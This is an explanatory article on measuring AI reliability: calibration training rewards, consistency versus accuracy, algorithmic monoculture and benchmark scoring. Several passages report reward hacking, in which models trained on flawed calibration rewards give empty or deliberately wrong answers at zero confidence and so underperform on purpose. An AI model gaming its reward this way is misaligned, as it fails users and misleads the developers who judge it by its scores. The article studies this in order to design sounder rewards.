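The Princeton study's predictability score is 1 minus the Brier score, without this adjustment, so an agent that always fails and always states 0% confidence would score a perfect 1. Suppose another agent can do only one task in 100. It always succeeds on that task and fails the rest, behaves the same way on each task whatever the conditions, and states 100% confidence on the task it can do and 0% on the others. Its overall reliability would be a perfect 1 with an accuracy of 1%. Rabanser and colleagues accept that a weak system can be highly reliable within its limits. They report accuracy separately, so a reader of their results would notice the low accuracy, but a developer who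 optimised only the reliability score might miss it.

The problem is worse when a model learns from the score, because it can choose which answer to give as well as how confident to be. If it honestly states confidence p in an answer, its expected Brier score is p(1 − p). For a model that is 80% sure of its best answer, the expected penalty for giving that answer is 0.16. If it instead gives an obviously wrong answer and states zero confidence, the penalty is zero.

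Damani and colleagues took a model they had already trained to answer correctly and continued training it with the Brier score as the only reward. The model learned to give empty or trivial answers with zero confidence, so its accuracy fell to 0% and its Brier score became perfect.

### Adding a reward for being right

The researchers' remedy is to pay the model for correctness too. They call the method reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), and its reward is

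reward = y − (q − y)².

Substituting the expected Brier score from above gives

expected reward = p − (q − p)² − p(1 − p)
= p² − (q − p)².

Stating q = p is still the best policy and earns p². Since p² rises with p, the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. An answer sure to be wrong now earns 0, and one sure to be right earns 1.

The correctness bonus has to be large enough, relative to the penalty for squared error, that a model can't gain by answering wrongly on purpose. If the penalty were doubled, a model that honestly reported its confidence p would score p(2p − 1) on average, which is negative whenever p is between 0 and one half. A model that was 40% sure would then do better to give an answer it knew was wrong and report zero confidence, which would score 0.

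The logarithmic score is also proper, but adding the same bonus to it doesn't work. It pays ln q for a right answer and ln(1 − q) for a wrong one, so with the bonus an honest model expects

p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p).

| Chance that the answer is right | Brier score alone | Correctness and Brier score | Correctness and log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 20% | −0.16 | 0.04 | −0.30 |
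| 50% | −0.25 | 0.25 | −0.19 |
| 80% | −0.16 | 0.64 | 0.30 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Under the log score, a deliberately wrong answer given with zero confidence scores 0, while an honest attempt with a 20% chance of success scores about −0.30 on average. The model would have to be about 65% sure of success before an honest attempt scored better than deliberate failure. A bigger bonus for correct answers would lower that threshold but never remove it, because the penalty for being right at a very low stated confidence has no limit.

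Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) generalise this into a simple test in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*. The test applies to rewards under which a model does best by stating its confidence honestly. Such a reward gives the model no reason to prefer a worse answer if, as stated confidence approaches zero, a right answer scores at least as much as a wrong one. The Brier score alone fails, because at zero confidence a right answer scores −1 and a wrong one scores 0. RLCR only just passes, because both score 0.

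They also connect these rewards to the stated penalties that Kalai and colleagues proposed. Imagine a separate test for every threshold t between 0 and 1, each charging t/(1 − t) for an error. A model with stated confidence q answers on every test where t is below q and abstains on the others. If each test counts with weight 2(1 − t), the total for a right answer is

∫₀^q 2(1 − t) dt = 1 − (1 − q)²,

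and the total for a wrong answer is

−∫₀^q 2t dt = −q².

These are the RLCR rewards, so scoring one stated probability is like asking the model the same question under every possible penalty, with more weight on the smaller penalties.

### What the training achieved

Damani and colleagues trained two versions of Qwen2.5-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters. They trained one on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from different paragraphs. They removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs from two thirds of these questions so that the model couldn't be sure of some answers. They trained the other on 15,000 maths problems. They then tested each version on its own subject and on other datasets.

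The table compares training on correctness alone with RLCR. The last column shows the Brier score that the RLCR model would have got by stating its average accuracy as its confidence on every question.

| Trained on → tested on | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Brier score | Constant confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA → HotpotQA | 63.0% → 62.1% | 0.37 → 0.03 | 0.50 → 0.69 | 0.37 → 0.21 | 0.24 |
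| HotpotQA → six other sets | 53.9% → 56.2% | 0.46 → 0.21 | 0.50 → 0.68 | 0.46 → 0.21 | 0.25 |
| Maths → maths | 72.9% → 72.7% | 0.26 → 0.10 | 0.47 → 0.67 | 0.28 → 0.17 | 0.20 |
| Maths → five other sets | 52.5% → 50.9% | 0.49 → 0.25 | 0.52 → 0.60 | 0.49 → 0.28 | 0.25 |

RLCR made the models much better calibrated with almost no loss of accuracy. The improvement carried over to new subjects, where training on correctness alone made calibration worse than it was before training.

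The results look more modest when compared with giving every answer the same confidence. On HotpotQA, the RLCR model was almost perfectly calibrated, but its Brier score was only slightly better than a constant 62% would have achieved. Most of its improvement over the other model came from eliminating overconfidence, and much less came from giving wrong answers lower confidence than right ones. On other subjects, the maths-trained model scored worse than a constant 51% would have, though nobody could have known that figure in advance.

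The benefit also varied between models. With Qwen3-8B, RLCR lowered ECE on HotpotQA only from 0.36 to 0.23, and the Brier score of 0.28 was again worse than a constant confidence would have given. With OLMo-2-7B, ECE fell from 0.38 to 0.09 and accuracy hardly changed. All these models are small, so the results are weak evidence about the largest systems.

The reward affected calibration more than the instructions did. Asking the correctness-only model to reason about its uncertainty before stating its confidence lowered its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34. A second model trained to judge the first model's answers did nearly as well as RLCR on HotpotQA, with an ECE of 0.07. On other subjects, however, its Brier score was 0.27, compared with 0.21 for RLCR. This approach also requires running two models.

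Evaluators have to watch accuracy as well as calibration, as one variant shows. Before RLCR training on maths, the researchers had the model imitate 500 written analyses of uncertainty. It became the best calibrated of the maths-trained models on other subjects, but its accuracy on them fell to 43.8%. The model often reached the right answer in its reasoning and then wrote down an unrelated number. Telling it not to put arbitrary numbers in its answers to non-maths questions raised accuracy to 49.8%.

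### When models exploit the reward

The theory predicts that adding a correctness bonus to the log score will encourage deliberate failure. Damani and colleagues found this in a toy task but not in a realistic one. In the toy task, the model saw up to five draws from an unknown distribution over five options and had to predict the next draw. It could also answer −1, which was never correct, and state zero confidence. Under the log score, it answered −1 almost every time and its accuracy was 0%. Under the Brier score, it kept predicting and got 34.4% right.

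On HotpotQA, the version with the log score reached 59.5% accuracy, a little below RLCR's 62.1%, and showed no sign of failing on purpose. One possible reason is that reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour the model already produces occasionally. The toy prompt explicitly offered the useless answer, but the HotpotQA prompts did not.

Tan and colleagues report that the exploit occurs on practical datasets. They trained models on HotpotQA and maths questions and found that badly designed rewards could lead a model to get selected questions wrong, while rewards that passed their test resisted this. A developer might easily miss these errors because average accuracy could still look respectable.

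A sound reward doesn't guarantee a good result either. The proof shows which behaviour earns the most reward, but training may not find that behaviour. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (Arora, Liu and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this with a maze in which an agent could attempt a difficult route to a goal worth 1 point or take an easy route to a safe square worth 0.4. Agents trained with two standard methods soon went to the safe square every time and never learned to solve the maze.

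Arora and colleagues also report the closest thing to a negative result for RLCR. They trained models on maths and had the RLCR version abstain whenever its stated confidence fell below a threshold. Their own method, which directly trains the model to abstain, gave more correct answers and fewer wrong ones. This is one comparison by researchers with a rival method, and it tests how well RLCR's confidence works for deciding when to abstain rather than how well calibrated it is.

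Other researchers have changed how the goals of accuracy and calibration interact. *RL-ARC* (2026) also asks the model for its confidence in its reasoning. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) describes DCPO, a method that trains the reasoning and the confidence statement separately because the updates for accuracy and calibration can conflict. RLCR's formula gives the two goals the same optimum, but improving both at once may still be difficult.

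### How well current models state their confidence

In the Princeton study, Rabanser and colleagues tested commercial models. After each task, they showed the agent the full record of what it had done and asked how confident it was in the result. Calibration was noticeably better in recent models, particularly Anthropic's Claude models. Discrimination generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models were worse than their predecessors.

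The researchers think calibration may have improved because developers are training for it, but can't confirm this. Rising accuracy could also explain part of the improvement. If a model's stated confidence is always 90%, its ECE falls from 0.30 to 0.10 as its accuracy rises from 60% to 80%, while its AUROC stays at 0.5. The model would look better calibrated, but its confidence still wouldn't distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. Comparing models of similar accuracy would help separate the two explanations.

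Errors in the answer key also make models look overconfident. An agent that solves a task and reports high confidence will seem badly calibrated if the key is wrong. When Rabanser and colleagues removed the faulty τ-bench tasks, predictability improved more than any other part of reliability, mostly because calibration improved.

Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, audited freely available models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, using five versions of each prompt. On MMLU-Pro, which has ten options per question, the five main models got 16% to 29% of answers right, but their stated confidence was 60 to 78 percentage points higher than their accuracy. All five were still overconfident when asked for a percentage instead of a decimal, so the overconfidence didn't depend on that one phrasing. On easier tests, stated confidence was often at least as well calibrated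 as the models' internal probabilities.

How often a model stated a usable number depended heavily on the prompt. With one prompt, Mistral-7B gave a readable confidence in only 0.2% of its replies when judging whether film reviews were positive. With other prompts, it usually did much better. An evaluator who discarded the unreadable replies and averaged the rest would be judging the model on a small and possibly unusual sample.

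Researchers use "token confidence" for two different figures computed from a model's internal probabilities. Suppose a model's next word is "A" with probability 3%, "B" with probability 1%, and something else, such as "The", with probability 96%. Its confidence in A is 3% if the evaluator uses the raw probability and 75% if the evaluator counts only A and B. In the audit, switching between the two figures changed ECE by 0.149 on average. In the most extreme case, ECE fell from 0.891 to 0.066, which moved the result from among the worst calibrated to among the best.

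### Whether agreement is a better signal

Agreement between repeated answers can also serve as a confidence score. If eight out of ten answers agree, the evaluator treats the model as 80% confident and can test that figure in the same ways as a stated confidence.

If confidence is measured by how often a model's answers agree, an error the model repeats every time gets a confidence of 100% and a Brier score of 1, the worst possible. Stated confidence could score better, because a model might always choose the same default answer and still report that it was guessing. But the small models in the audit mostly reported being sure when they were wrong.

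Splitting the Vanguard finance study's answers into those with agreement of at least 0.8 and those below it gives a rough AUROC of 0.66 for agreement as a signal of correctness. RLCR's stated confidence scored 0.69 on HotpotQA and 0.68 on average across the other datasets. The models and questions were too different for these figures to show which signal is better, but both signals fail to separate many errors from right answers.

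Combining stated confidence with voting seems to work better than using either alone. Damani and colleagues had the RLCR model answer each question several times and weighted each vote by its stated confidence. This chose the right answer more often than a plain majority vote or taking the most confident response. They measured the accuracy of the chosen answer, so the result doesn't show whether stated confidence or the vote would be better calibrated on its own.

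Asking a model the same question repeatedly can also expose unreliable confidence statements. If it gives three incompatible answers and claims to be 70% sure of each, its confidence adds up to 210%. Damani and colleagues added up the average confidence for each distinct answer and found that the RLCR model's totals were close to 100% on HotpotQA. On other datasets its totals were often higher, though closer to 100% than the correctness-only model's.

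The better signal may also depend on how developers trained the model. Training on correctness alone left the HotpotQA model claiming near-certainty about everything, so its stated confidence was useless for finding errors. The probabilities it assigned to the words of its final answer were more informative, with an AUROC of 0.72, slightly higher than that of RLCR's stated confidence. But these probabilities were also far too high, because the model had already settled on an answer in its reasoning before writing it out. Majority-vote training instead makes agreement a worse signal because, as Yang and colleagues found, the model's answers become nearly unanimous even when many are wrong.

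## Whether predictable behaviour deserves reward in itself

Two systems can be equally accurate even if one repeats the same mistakes and the other makes mistakes at random. There are three arguments for preferring the first: people can plan around behaviour they can anticipate, developers can fix mistakes that recur in the same cases, and a fair system treats like cases alike. But people have to discover the mistakes before they can plan around them or fix them, and a system that makes the same mistake in every case also treats like cases alike.

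### Anticipating what a system will do

Rabanser and colleagues think that a system that fails in expected ways is better than one that fails rarely but unpredictably. They draw on engineering fields where failures can kill. The US Federal Aviation Administration, for example, requires flight-critical software to be deterministic, so that the same inputs always produce the same outputs. They call an agent that always succeeds on the same 60% of tasks "far more manageable" than one with a 60% chance of success on every task.

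The benefit can be large for a repeated task. Suppose an office worker has the same task to do ten times and can see whether each result is right. Agent A, from the section on repeated runs, either always or never manages a given task, so the worker can stop using it after one failure. On average, the worker gets six successes and 0.4 failures from A, compared with six successes and four failures from Agent B, which succeeds 60% of the time on everything.

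If the worker can't tell whether the results are right, the benefit disappears. A then averages four failures too, because it has a 40% chance of failing all ten times. There is also no benefit if the task comes up only once, since either agent has a 60% chance of getting it right.

When an agent behaves consistently, people can therefore learn from experience which tasks it will fail, but they can't tell in advance. They also have to recognise the next task of the same kind, and Vafa and colleagues found that people often misjudge which questions a model can answer. An agent could warn people by stating low confidence, but on GAIA the newest agents are no better than older ones at telling their successes from their failures.

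People also rely on help they can't predict, provided they can check it. Rabanser and colleagues point out that coding assistants became popular despite imperfect reliability, because a programmer reviews each suggestion before it takes effect. They argue that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable if it works unattended.

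### Finding and fixing a repeated fault

Rabanser and colleagues also argue that developers can debug a fixed set of failures, or put guardrails around it. To test this, suppose two agents each decide 1,000 refund requests and get 100 wrong. One always gets the same kind of request wrong, say the 100 for orders paid for with gift cards. The other has a 10% chance of getting each request wrong. The agents can only approve or deny, so two wrong decisions on the same request always agree.

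| | Always wrong on gift cards | Wrong at random |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions in one run | 100 | 100 |
| Requests on which two runs disagree | 0 | 180 |
| Wrong decisions left if an employee settles the disagreements | 100 | 10 |
| Wrong decisions left after a vote of three runs | 100 | 28 |
| Chance that checking 50 decisions finds an error | 99.5% | 99.5% |
| Wrong decisions left after one repair | 0 | 100 |

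When the correct answers aren't known, the random agent's errors are much easier to find than the gift-card agent's. If the airline runs every request through the random agent twice, 90 of the first run's 100 errors show up as disagreements between the runs, along with another 90 requests that only the second run gets wrong. The gift-card agent gives the same answer both times, so a second run reveals none of its errors.

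Checking 50 decisions against known answers gives the gift-card agent the advantage. The chance that the sample includes at least one gift-card order is 1 − 0.9⁵⁰, or about 99.5%. An engineer needs more than one error to see a pattern, and the chance of finding at least two is 97%, and at least three, 89%. The engineer can then correct the rule, or send all gift-card orders to an employee in the meantime. The check is equally likely to find the random agent's errors, but they have no common pattern that an engineer could correct.

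This advantage depends on the errors sharing a cause. If the first agent instead made 100 unrelated mistakes and repeated each one every time, the check would find about five of them, and fixing those would leave about 95. Rare faults are also easy to miss. If customers used gift cards for only 10 of the 1,000 orders, a check of 50 decisions would miss the problem about 60% of the time.

The airline can reduce random errors without diagnosing their causes. Taking a vote across five runs would cut them to about nine on average, but it would have to pay for the extra runs.

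The gift-card fault affects every run in the same way, so it is easy to fix once somebody knows about it, but developers can't find it by comparing runs. The argument that consistent faults are easier to fix therefore supports rewarding consistency only when developers also check answers against an outside standard.

### Noise as a cost

Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein make a more general case against inconsistency in their book *Noise: A Flaw in Human Judgment* (2021). In McKinsey Quarterly's *Sounding the alarm on system noise*, Sibony defines noise as unwanted variability in professional judgements. He describes an investment firm that asked its analysts to value a company from the same accounts. On average, any two analysts' valuations differed by 44%.

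On a University of Chicago podcast about the book, Sunstein gives two reasons why noise is bad: it is unfair, and the mistakes add up. A 2022 LSE review of the book also reports the authors' view that noise doesn't cancel out. If an agent wrongly denies one refund and wrongly approves another, it has granted the right number of refunds but made two mistakes.

The second reason is an argument for accuracy, because an accuracy score already counts those mistakes. Kahneman told Nesterak in *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About 'Noise'* that bias and noise are equivalent types of error, so replacing noise with an equal amount of bias doesn't make decisions more accurate. Econlib quotes *Noise* as saying that noise can create "rampant injustice, high economic costs, and errors of many kinds". Of these harms, only injustice is a reason to value consistency separately from accuracy.

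Kahneman told Nesterak that the book is mainly about differences between people, such as two judges who would give the same defendant different sentences. A language model that serves every customer is a single system, but if its decisions vary between runs, a customer's outcome still depends on chance. Sunstein says on the podcast that algorithms aren't noisy because they give the same answer every time, which is true of a fixed formula but not of most language models.

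### Treating like cases alike

If an agent refunds only one of two customers with identical orders, the other can complain about unequal treatment without knowing the refund policy. Sunstein (2022), in *Governing by Algorithm?*, argues that algorithms prevent such unequal treatment to the extent that they eliminate noise, but warns that they can also encode discrimination.

Equal treatment can't justify many extra errors, however. Suppose ten customers are all entitled to refunds. One agent refunds five at random, and another refuses all ten. The second agent treats everyone alike, but it leaves five people worse off and helps nobody. Philosophers call this the levelling-down objection to equality. Equal treatment is a better reason for choosing between systems that make about the same number of errors.

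Treating like cases alike also means responding to differences that matter. A model that refuses bail to every suspect is consistent, but it ignores facts that should affect the decision. American judges similarly complained that the mandatory sentencing guidelines Congress introduced in 1984 took too little account of the individual case.

But the sentencing guidelines also show that reducing noise doesn't always entrench bias. According to the University of Chicago podcast, harsh judges gave sentences almost three months longer than other judges did while the guidelines were mandatory. That gap doubled after the Supreme Court made the guidelines advisory in 2005, and the racial gap in sentences for the same crime also widened. However, anyone could read and criticise the guidelines, while the rule behind a model's consistent decisions may not be written down anywhere.

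### When the same people lose every time

Two systems that make the same number of errors can distribute them very differently. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) studies what happens when many decision-makers use the same algorithm. A common worry is that applicants whom the algorithm undervalues could be "locked out of the market".

Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, call this outcome homogenization and measure it by comparing the number of people whom every decision-maker fails with the number one would expect if the failures were unrelated:

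homogenization = share of people whom everyone fails ÷ product of the failure rates.

Suppose 1,000 people who qualify for a loan each apply to three lenders, and each lender wrongly refuses 10% of them. The lenders either use three models with unrelated errors or share one model that always gives an applicant the same answer.

| Wrong refusals | Applicants, separate models | Applicants, shared model |
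|---|---|---|
| None | 729 | 900 |
| One | 243 | 0 |
| Two | 27 | 0 |
| Three | 1 | 100 |

Both systems make 300 wrong refusals, but homogenization is 1 with separate models and 100 with the shared one. If people need only one loan, the separate models leave one person without a loan and the shared model leaves 100. If every refusal does the same amount of harm, the total harm is equal, but the shared model concentrates it on 100 people instead of spreading it across 271. So which distribution is worse depends on whether a second or third refusal does more damage than the first.

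Sharing a model has this effect only if the model is consistent. If all three lenders used one model whose errors varied at random from run to run, the results would match those in the column for separate models. Making that model more consistent without making it more accurate would concentrate its errors on the same people.

Separate models can also make the same errors. Bommasani and colleagues found that training models on the same data reliably increased homogenization on three fairness datasets. Building on the same foundation model, a general model adapted for particular tasks, had mixed effects that depended on the method of adaptation. These experiments used older models. In the newer finance study by Zhang and colleagues, GPT-5.5 and Claude had a homogenization of 6.3 based on their shared errors, though hard questions probably explain some of it.

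### Does a shared rule exclude more people?

Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, argue that the worry about exclusion in hiring is mostly mistaken. (Raghavan also co-wrote the 2021 paper.) If 90 firms each hire one of 100 candidates, ten people go without a job whether or not the firms share a ranking. A candidate rejected by one firm can still be hired by another, because the runner-up at one firm may be the top remaining candidate at the next.

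If we know nothing about the rankings, each candidate's risk of being left out is also the same whether the firms share a ranking or use separate ones. With three candidates and two firms that each hire one person, a shared ranking leaves out a given candidate in 2 of the 6 possible orders, and separate rankings do so in 12 of the 36 possible pairs, which is one third in both cases.

Hedden and Raghavan's reply works only if the number of places is fixed. They accept that separate algorithms would let more people through if every firm hired anyone above a fixed score, but say that this amounts to imagining more jobs. Their reply doesn't apply to refunds or to questions that people ask a chatbot, because the number of refunds or answers isn't fixed. When an agent wrongly denies a refund, no other customer gets it instead.

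They also doubt that a shared algorithm would exclude the same people every year, since a decent algorithm would respond to new qualifications and recent performance. Separate algorithms can also exclude the same person repeatedly. Suppose one firm ranks three candidates A, B, C and the other ranks them C, B, A, so the firms hire A and C. If both reverse their rankings the next year, they hire the same two people and B is left out again. But unlike a candidate who can gain new qualifications, a customer whom a consistent agent has wrongly refused can't improve the facts of an old order.

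Hedden and Raghavan add that discrimination may be easier to detect when firms share an algorithm, because its ranking directly determines who gets hired. When firms use separate algorithms, the outcome also depends on how the rankings interact and which firm hires first. Even with a shared algorithm, someone has to look for the problem, as with the gift-card fault.

Another response to exclusion is to give everyone a chance. The philosopher John Broome holds that when people have equal claims to something indivisible, fairness requires giving them equal chances of getting it. Hedden and Raghavan reply that job candidates don't have equal claims, and that always choosing the same candidate can be closer to the fair chances than choosing at random. If two candidates should have chances of 90% and 10%, giving the job to the stronger candidate is closer to those chances than tossing a coin.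 An inconsistent refund agent is even harder to defend as a fair lottery, because a customer who meets the policy is entitled to a refund rather than a 60% chance of one.

### When agreement makes decisions worse

Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that two firms can each have good reason to adopt a shared algorithm that is more accurate than their own judgement, yet hire worse people overall. This is their main result, and it concerns the quality of decisions rather than fairness.

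A small example based on their model shows how. Three candidates are worth 10, 5 and 0 points to either firm, and the firms hire one each, in random order. Each firm's own ranking is a noisy version of the true order, and each pair of candidates in the wrong order halves a ranking's probability. The first hire is worth 7.14 points on average. The second is worth 5.27 if the second firm uses its own independent ranking, and 5 if it takes the next name on the first firm's list. The average is higher with an independent ranking because it may place highly a good candidate whom the first ranking underrated.

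Suppose a more accurate shared algorithm raises the value of the first hire to 7.36 points. Each firm does better by using it, whatever the other firm does. But when both use it, the second hire is still worth 5, so the two hires are worth a total of 12.36 points, compared with 12.41 when both firms rely on their own judgement.

The loss in this example is tiny. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) puts an upper limit on the loss in another model of a hiring market and concludes that monoculture doesn't seem to be a grave risk to overall welfare there. Hedden and Raghavan also point out that one algorithm could combine the judgements of many different algorithms and do at least as well as they do, though they are unsure whether this is practical.

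### Questions with no agreed answer

Some questions have no answer key because people disagree about the right answer. Consistency may then be the only thing a tester can measure, but it isn't always desirable. Kahneman told Nesterak that noise is a problem mainly when an organisation wants to speak "with one voice". He wouldn't want all film reviewers to agree, or all creative work to be the same.

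Consistency makes sense for a chatbot's policy on borderline requests. Someone who asks how to pick a lock could be a locked-out tenant or a burglar, and reasonable people can disagree about whether the model should answer, but few would want the decision to depend on chance. If the model refuses 80% of the time, and each attempt is independent, someone who asks ten times has an 89% chance of getting at least one answer. Most tenants who ask once would get no answer, while a burglar who keeps asking usually would. Always answering would help the tenants, and always refusing would at least stop the burglar from getting an answer by asking again.

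Kahneman recommends that organisations measure how much their employees' judgements vary by running a noise audit, in which several employees independently judge the same realistic case. The audit doesn't require a correct answer. In one that he and Nesterak discuss, insurance executives expected their underwriters' judgements to vary by about 10%, but the figure was 55%. A developer could run a similar audit by giving a model the same borderline requests many times and in different wordings. This would show whether the model has a stable policy, but not whether the policy is sensible, because a model that refused every question containing the word "lock" would also pass.

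Moral advice is a harder case. If someone asks whether to move an elderly parent into a care home, the recommendation shouldn't vary between runs. But if thoughtful people are split 60–40, a model that always recommends the majority view gives millions of users the same side of a contested question. Recommending each view in proportion to its support would preserve variety across users, but chance would decide which view each user got. A model could avoid both problems by explaining both views every time, along with the facts that might favour one or the other.

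In creative work, users often want variety. Rabanser and colleagues accept that a brainstorming tool that always produced the same ideas would score well on consistency but work poorly. They also warn that training for consistency could discourage the exploration through which models find new strategies. But some parts of a creative task should stay fixed. Someone who asks for ten slogans of at most eight words wants ten different slogans, all within the limit.

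### Changing an answer for a good reason

A test that only counts changed answers can't distinguish arbitrary changes from sensible ones. Suppose a user asks whether it would be wrong to miss a friend's wedding to finish a work project, and the model says yes. The model has a good reason to change its answer if the user then explains that the project is an urgent repair to a hospital's power supply, but not if the user only says, "I was really hoping you'd say no."

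A tester can check whether a change in a model's answer is principled by adding and removing the relevant fact. The answer should change when the user mentions the hospital and change back when the user leaves it out, however the user words the question. The same fact should also matter in similar cases, such as missing a birthday party instead of a wedding. If the answer depends on whether the user mentions the hospital first or last, or on how hard the user pushes, the change isn't principled.

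However, choosing which facts should matter requires a moral judgement. Someone who thinks people should never break a promise would say the hospital makes no difference. Developers face the same problem in consistency training, where they have to decide which cues a model should ignore. A test of moral consistency therefore needs some agreement on which differences between cases are relevant, even if people don't agree on the right answer.

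## Designing a benchmark that scores both

Evaluators who measure both accuracy and consistency can publish two numbers or combine them into one. The choice can change which model ranks first, and some combined scores give a model extra points for repeating a wrong answer.

### Two models under five scores

Suppose a benchmark has ten questions, each in five wordings. A model called Steady gets six questions right in every wording. For each of the other four, it gives the same wrong answer in every wording. A model called Variable gets four questions right in all five wordings, four more in four wordings, and the last two in two wordings. Its wrong answers to each of those last two questions differ.

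In the table, r is the share of a question's wordings that the model gets right.

| Score | Calculation | Steady | Variable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Average of r | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Consistency | Share of pairs of answers to the same question that match | 1.00 | 0.66 |
| Right in at least four wordings | Share of questions with r ≥ 0.8 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Right in every wording | Share of questions with r = 1 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
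| Equal-weight average | (accuracy + consistency) ÷ 2 | 0.80 | 0.73 |

Variable leads on accuracy and when four right answers out of five are enough. Steady leads on the other three.

Suppose Steady gave five different wrong answers to each question it gets wrong, instead of repeating one. Its accuracy and its two threshold scores would stay at 0.60, but its consistency would fall to 0.60 and its equal-weight average would fall from 0.80 to 0.60. Steady therefore gains 0.20 on the average by repeating its mistakes. A model that got every question wrong, but gave the same wrong answer to a question each time, would have an average of 0.50.

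The weights are also arbitrary. Steady leads at equal weights, but Variable overtakes it once accuracy counts for more than about 63% of the total. Multiplying accuracy by consistency would at least give zero to a model that is always wrong, but it would still reward Steady for repetition, giving it 0.60 instead of 0.36.

Averages can also hide rare disasters, so Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score. An agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the other 1% would still have a high average.

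Giving credit for a question only when the model answers every wording of it correctly, which is pass^k applied to rewordings, doesn't reward repeated mistakes. But a question the model always gets wrong and one it gets right four times out of five both score zero, so a user can't tell from the score which kind of failure to expect.

Publishing both numbers keeps that information. *SCORE* (Nalbandyan, Shahbazyan and Bakhturina, 2025), from NVIDIA, reports the range of a model's accuracy next to its consistency rate, which is the share of matching pairs used in the table. When the researchers repeated questions at a temperature of 0.7, the smallest of their models, Qwen-2 7B, had the highest consistency on two exam-style benchmarks, AGIEval (95.8%) and MMLU-Pro (92.5%), despite low accuracy on both. A reader who sees both numbers can spot such a model. However, two numbers don't produce a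 ranking, so anyone choosing a model must still decide how much weight to give each.

### Accuracy at a required level of consistency

The two threshold rows in the table are examples of minimum-consistency accuracy, a measure from the Consistency-Accuracy Toolkit that Cavalin, Sanctos and colleagues (2026), in *CAT*, developed at IBM. For a threshold c between 0 and 1,

MCA(c) = share of questions with r ≥ c.

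Plotting MCA(c) against c gives a curve that starts at 1, since every question passes a threshold of zero, and never rises. Steady's curve drops immediately to 0.60 and stays there. Variable's curve stays at 1 up to a threshold of 0.4, is 0.80 from there up to a threshold of 0.8, and is 0.40 beyond that. A hospital that needs the same right answer every time would look at the right-hand end of the curve, and a programmer who can check the output might care more about the middle.

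The toolkit defines consistency as the share of a model's answers to a question that are right. A wrong answer repeated every time therefore scores zero at any threshold above zero, just as a mix of different wrong answers does. This avoids rewarding consistent errors, but the curve can't reveal them.

Rankings change on real models too. Cavalin and colleagues gave eight small models the 1,273 questions of MedQA, with the answer options in ten different orders. On a single pass, Bio-Medical-Llama-3-8B, a version of Llama with extra medical training, got 70.3% of the questions right and Llama-3-8B-Instruct got 56.6%. But Bio-Medical-Llama-3-8B got only 33.2% right in all ten orders, while Llama-3-8B-Instruct got 39.0%. The second gap is about three times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be chance.

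The toolkit also summarises the curve in a single number, the CORE index, which multiplies the area under the curve by a measure of how close the curve is to a flat line at 1. The index contains almost no information about consistency, although Cavalin and colleagues present it as a measure of the trade-off between accuracy and consistency. Each question counts towards the curve at every threshold up to its own r, so it contributes r to the area, and the whole area equals average accuracy. The other factor uses dynamic time warping, which measures the distance between two curves after stretching them to match. If the distance compares heights, stretching can't bring a curve any closer to a flat line, so this factor also depends only on average accuracy.

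CORE should therefore be close to accuracy squared, which would give Steady about 0.36 and Variable about 0.64. The published figures support this. On three of the four benchmarks, squaring a model's average accuracy gives its CORE score to within about 0.02, and the two measures rank the eight models in the same order, apart from one tie. On the fourth, ARC-Challenge, the difference is up to 0.09. An evaluator who wants to know about consistency should look at the curve itself.

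### How far wording and answer order move accuracy

The NVIDIA study is a useful record of how unstable scores were among open models of 2024. Nalbandyan and colleagues tried ten prompts and set aside one that lowered every model's score sharply. Across the other nine, a model's accuracy still varied by 1.3 to 15.2 percentage points on MMLU-Pro and by 1.5 to 10.6 on AGIEval. (The abstract gives a lower maximum of 10 for MMLU-Pro.)

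Changing the order of the answers moved MMLU-Pro accuracy by 4 to 13.5 points. Llama-3.1 405B led Llama-3.1 70B by 70.5% to 69.5% in one order and by about 75% to 63% in another. The test is harsher than ordinary shuffling because it puts every correct answer at A in one version, at B in the next, and so on. A model that tends to pick A therefore scores higher on the first version and lower on the others.

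A newer study by Karmakar and Chatterjee found even larger swings in small models. They measured the gap between the best and worst of four prompts. When the models judged whether film reviews were positive, the gap was 8.4 points for Phi-4-mini and 50 points for Mistral-7B. Across the ten models they tested, which had 1 to 8 billion parameters, no correlation between size and the gap was statistically significant.

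Such ranges are hard to compare between studies because the gap between best and worst tends to grow with the number of prompts. If each prompt's accuracy were drawn at random from a bell curve, the expected range would be about 2.1 standard deviations with four prompts and 3.1 with ten. A standard deviation would be easier to compare.

### Rewordings and scorers that change the test

Some apparent inconsistency comes from the test. The prompt that NVIDIA set aside told models to reply with a single letter. This may have stopped them from working through the question, which would change the task as well as its wording.

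Karmakar and Chatterjee found a clearer fault in a scoring program. They asked models to reason before answering science questions from ARC-Challenge, but the program read only the first character of each reply, so it marked a reply beginning with "The" wrong whatever answer the model reached. The average accuracy of five models appeared to fall from 79.6% to 14.2%. When the researchers searched the same replies for phrases such as "Final answer: B", they recovered 93.8% of the loss on average.

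The same kind of fault may explain their most extreme result. One model's accuracy on the film reviews varied by 91.6 points between prompts, so its accuracy with the worst prompt was at most 8.4%, on a task where guessing gives about 50%. It seems more likely that the program failed to read the answers than that the model understood film reviews so badly.

Rewordings also need to be checked. Faghih and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini write the paraphrases and dropped any that shared at least 80% of their words with the original. They kept the rest only if a model judged that the paraphrase and the original asked for the same information, and a second program found that each implied the other.

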